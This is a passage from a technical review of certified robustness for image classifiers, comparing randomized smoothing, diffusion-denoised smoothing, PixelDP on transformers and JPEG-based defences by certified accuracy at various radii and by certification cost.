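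Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report the highest figures in the table. They search for noise that makes the denoised picture hardest to classify, then train the classifier on the result. However, they certified only 100 pictures, so the margin of error at radius 0.5 is about nine points. FT-CADIS's 71.9% is more dependable because it comes from 1,000 pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 29% at radius 3.0, which guarantees robustness to l∞ changes of about two grey levels.

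*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies noise-based certificates to an encoder's features. It reports much higher percentages for CLIP, from 86.7% at the smallest radius to 50.0% at the largest. Its clean accuracy of 95.9% is almost five points above that of the best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's data, so the test was probably easier than the standard one with 1,000 classes. For that reason, its results do not belong in the table.

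Each row of the table combines results from more than one classifier, because each study picks the best noise level for each radius. With σ = 0.25, the BEiT-large of Carlini and colleagues reaches 71.1% at radius 0.5 but falls to 0% at 1.0, because the limit of 3.2σ is 0.8 at this noise level. With σ = 1.0, it reaches 29.5% at radius 2.0, but only 50.0% at 0.5 and 60.0% on clean pictures.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level separately for each picture. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii, so no perturbation within it can change the noise level or the label. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. In the same study, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at every radius up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 did better at 2.0. The method's advantage is that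 one classifier covers the whole range of radii.

### Convolutional networks and transformers under noise

Transformers hold the best results, but they also had better denoisers and more pretraining data than the earlier ResNets. Carlini and colleagues compared the two types on CIFAR-10 with the same diffusion denoiser:

| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
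| ViT-B/16 | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Wide ResNet, fine-tuned on denoised pictures | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on denoised pictures | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminates the transformer's lead and slightly reverses it at the two larger radii. The original gap therefore mostly reflects how well each model classifies denoised images without having been trained on them. The transformer's larger pretraining set may explain its initial advantage.

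Architecture matters more when noise is added inside the network, as in PixelDP, an older method whose certified accuracy on ImageNet is only 16% at radius 0.5. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved PixelDP from convolutional networks to transformers. It still worked with Gaussian noise, but accuracy fell to chance with Laplace noise. They traced the failure to a limit on the weights of the transformer's patch layer, which shrank the signal to about 4% of the noise. Training worked again with a different limit, and they showed how to certify the repaired networks.

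Adversarial training can strengthen these guarantees because it can make the votes more consistent. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier, reached 56% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for training on random noise. Yan and colleagues also found gains for transformers on three small-image datasets. Adversarial training therefore combines better with smoothing than with the compressor in *Keep It Real*, which made adversarially trained networks less accurate.

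### Why a denoiser or JPEG alone has no certificate

The proof depends on the overlap between the noise distributions around x and x′. Without added noise, each distribution shrinks to a single point and the certified radius is zero. The label of one denoised image, f(D(x)), then does not determine the label of another, f(D(x′)), however close x′ is to x.

DiffPure adds Gaussian noise, so a defender could run it many times, count the votes and compute a certificate, but the certified radius would be small. Noise of about 40 grey levels, as in the earlier purification example, corresponds to a σ of about 0.17. With that σ, 10,000 votes could prove an l2 radius of at most about 0.5. An l∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture can have an l2 norm of 1.7, well outside that radius.

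Plain JPEG compression has no certificate, for the same reason that a plain denoiser has none. Its rounding can enlarge a change, as in the earlier worked example. SHIELD's random quality settings do not provide a certificate either, because the possible compressed versions of x and x′ need not overlap.

A defender could add Gaussian noise first, then compress, classify and vote. The noise and the vote, not the compression, would give that pipeline a valid certificate. JPEG would probably be a poor denoiser, since it cannot restore much of a picture under noise of 128 grey levels. If the defender compressed before adding the noise, the certificate would apply only to the compressed picture, and a small change to the original could move the compressed picture outside the certified radius.

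### Thousands of runs per picture

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) measured how long it takes to certify one ImageNet picture on an A800 data-centre processor. DensePure, one of the methods they tested, repeats its five denoising steps five times for each noisy copy. The run counts leave out the small first batch used to guess the winning class.

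| Method | Denoiser runs | Classifier runs | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise | 0 | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s |
| Diffusion denoiser, one step | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s |
| DensePure | 250,000 | 50,000 | 52 min 20 s |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller network | 0 | 10,000 | 6 s |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper network | 0 | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s |

Lei and colleagues save time by doing without a separate denoiser. They train one transformer to produce similar features for noisy and clean versions of a picture. At radius 0.5, their smaller network certified 62.6% of pictures using 10,000 noisy copies of each, compared with 61.0% for the one-step diffusion denoiser in the same study.

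Classifying a picture without computing its certified radius takes far fewer runs. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also exploit abstention by finding a change within the certified radius that splits the vote almost evenly. The correct class would still win with unlimited copies, but with a limited sample its lead may be too small for the classifier to give an answer.

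*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that certification can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies with little loss. This would make certification much more practical for large models, but only for small radii. With 100 copies and the usual 99.9% confidence, the largest provable radius is 1.5σ, or 0.75 when σ is 0.5.
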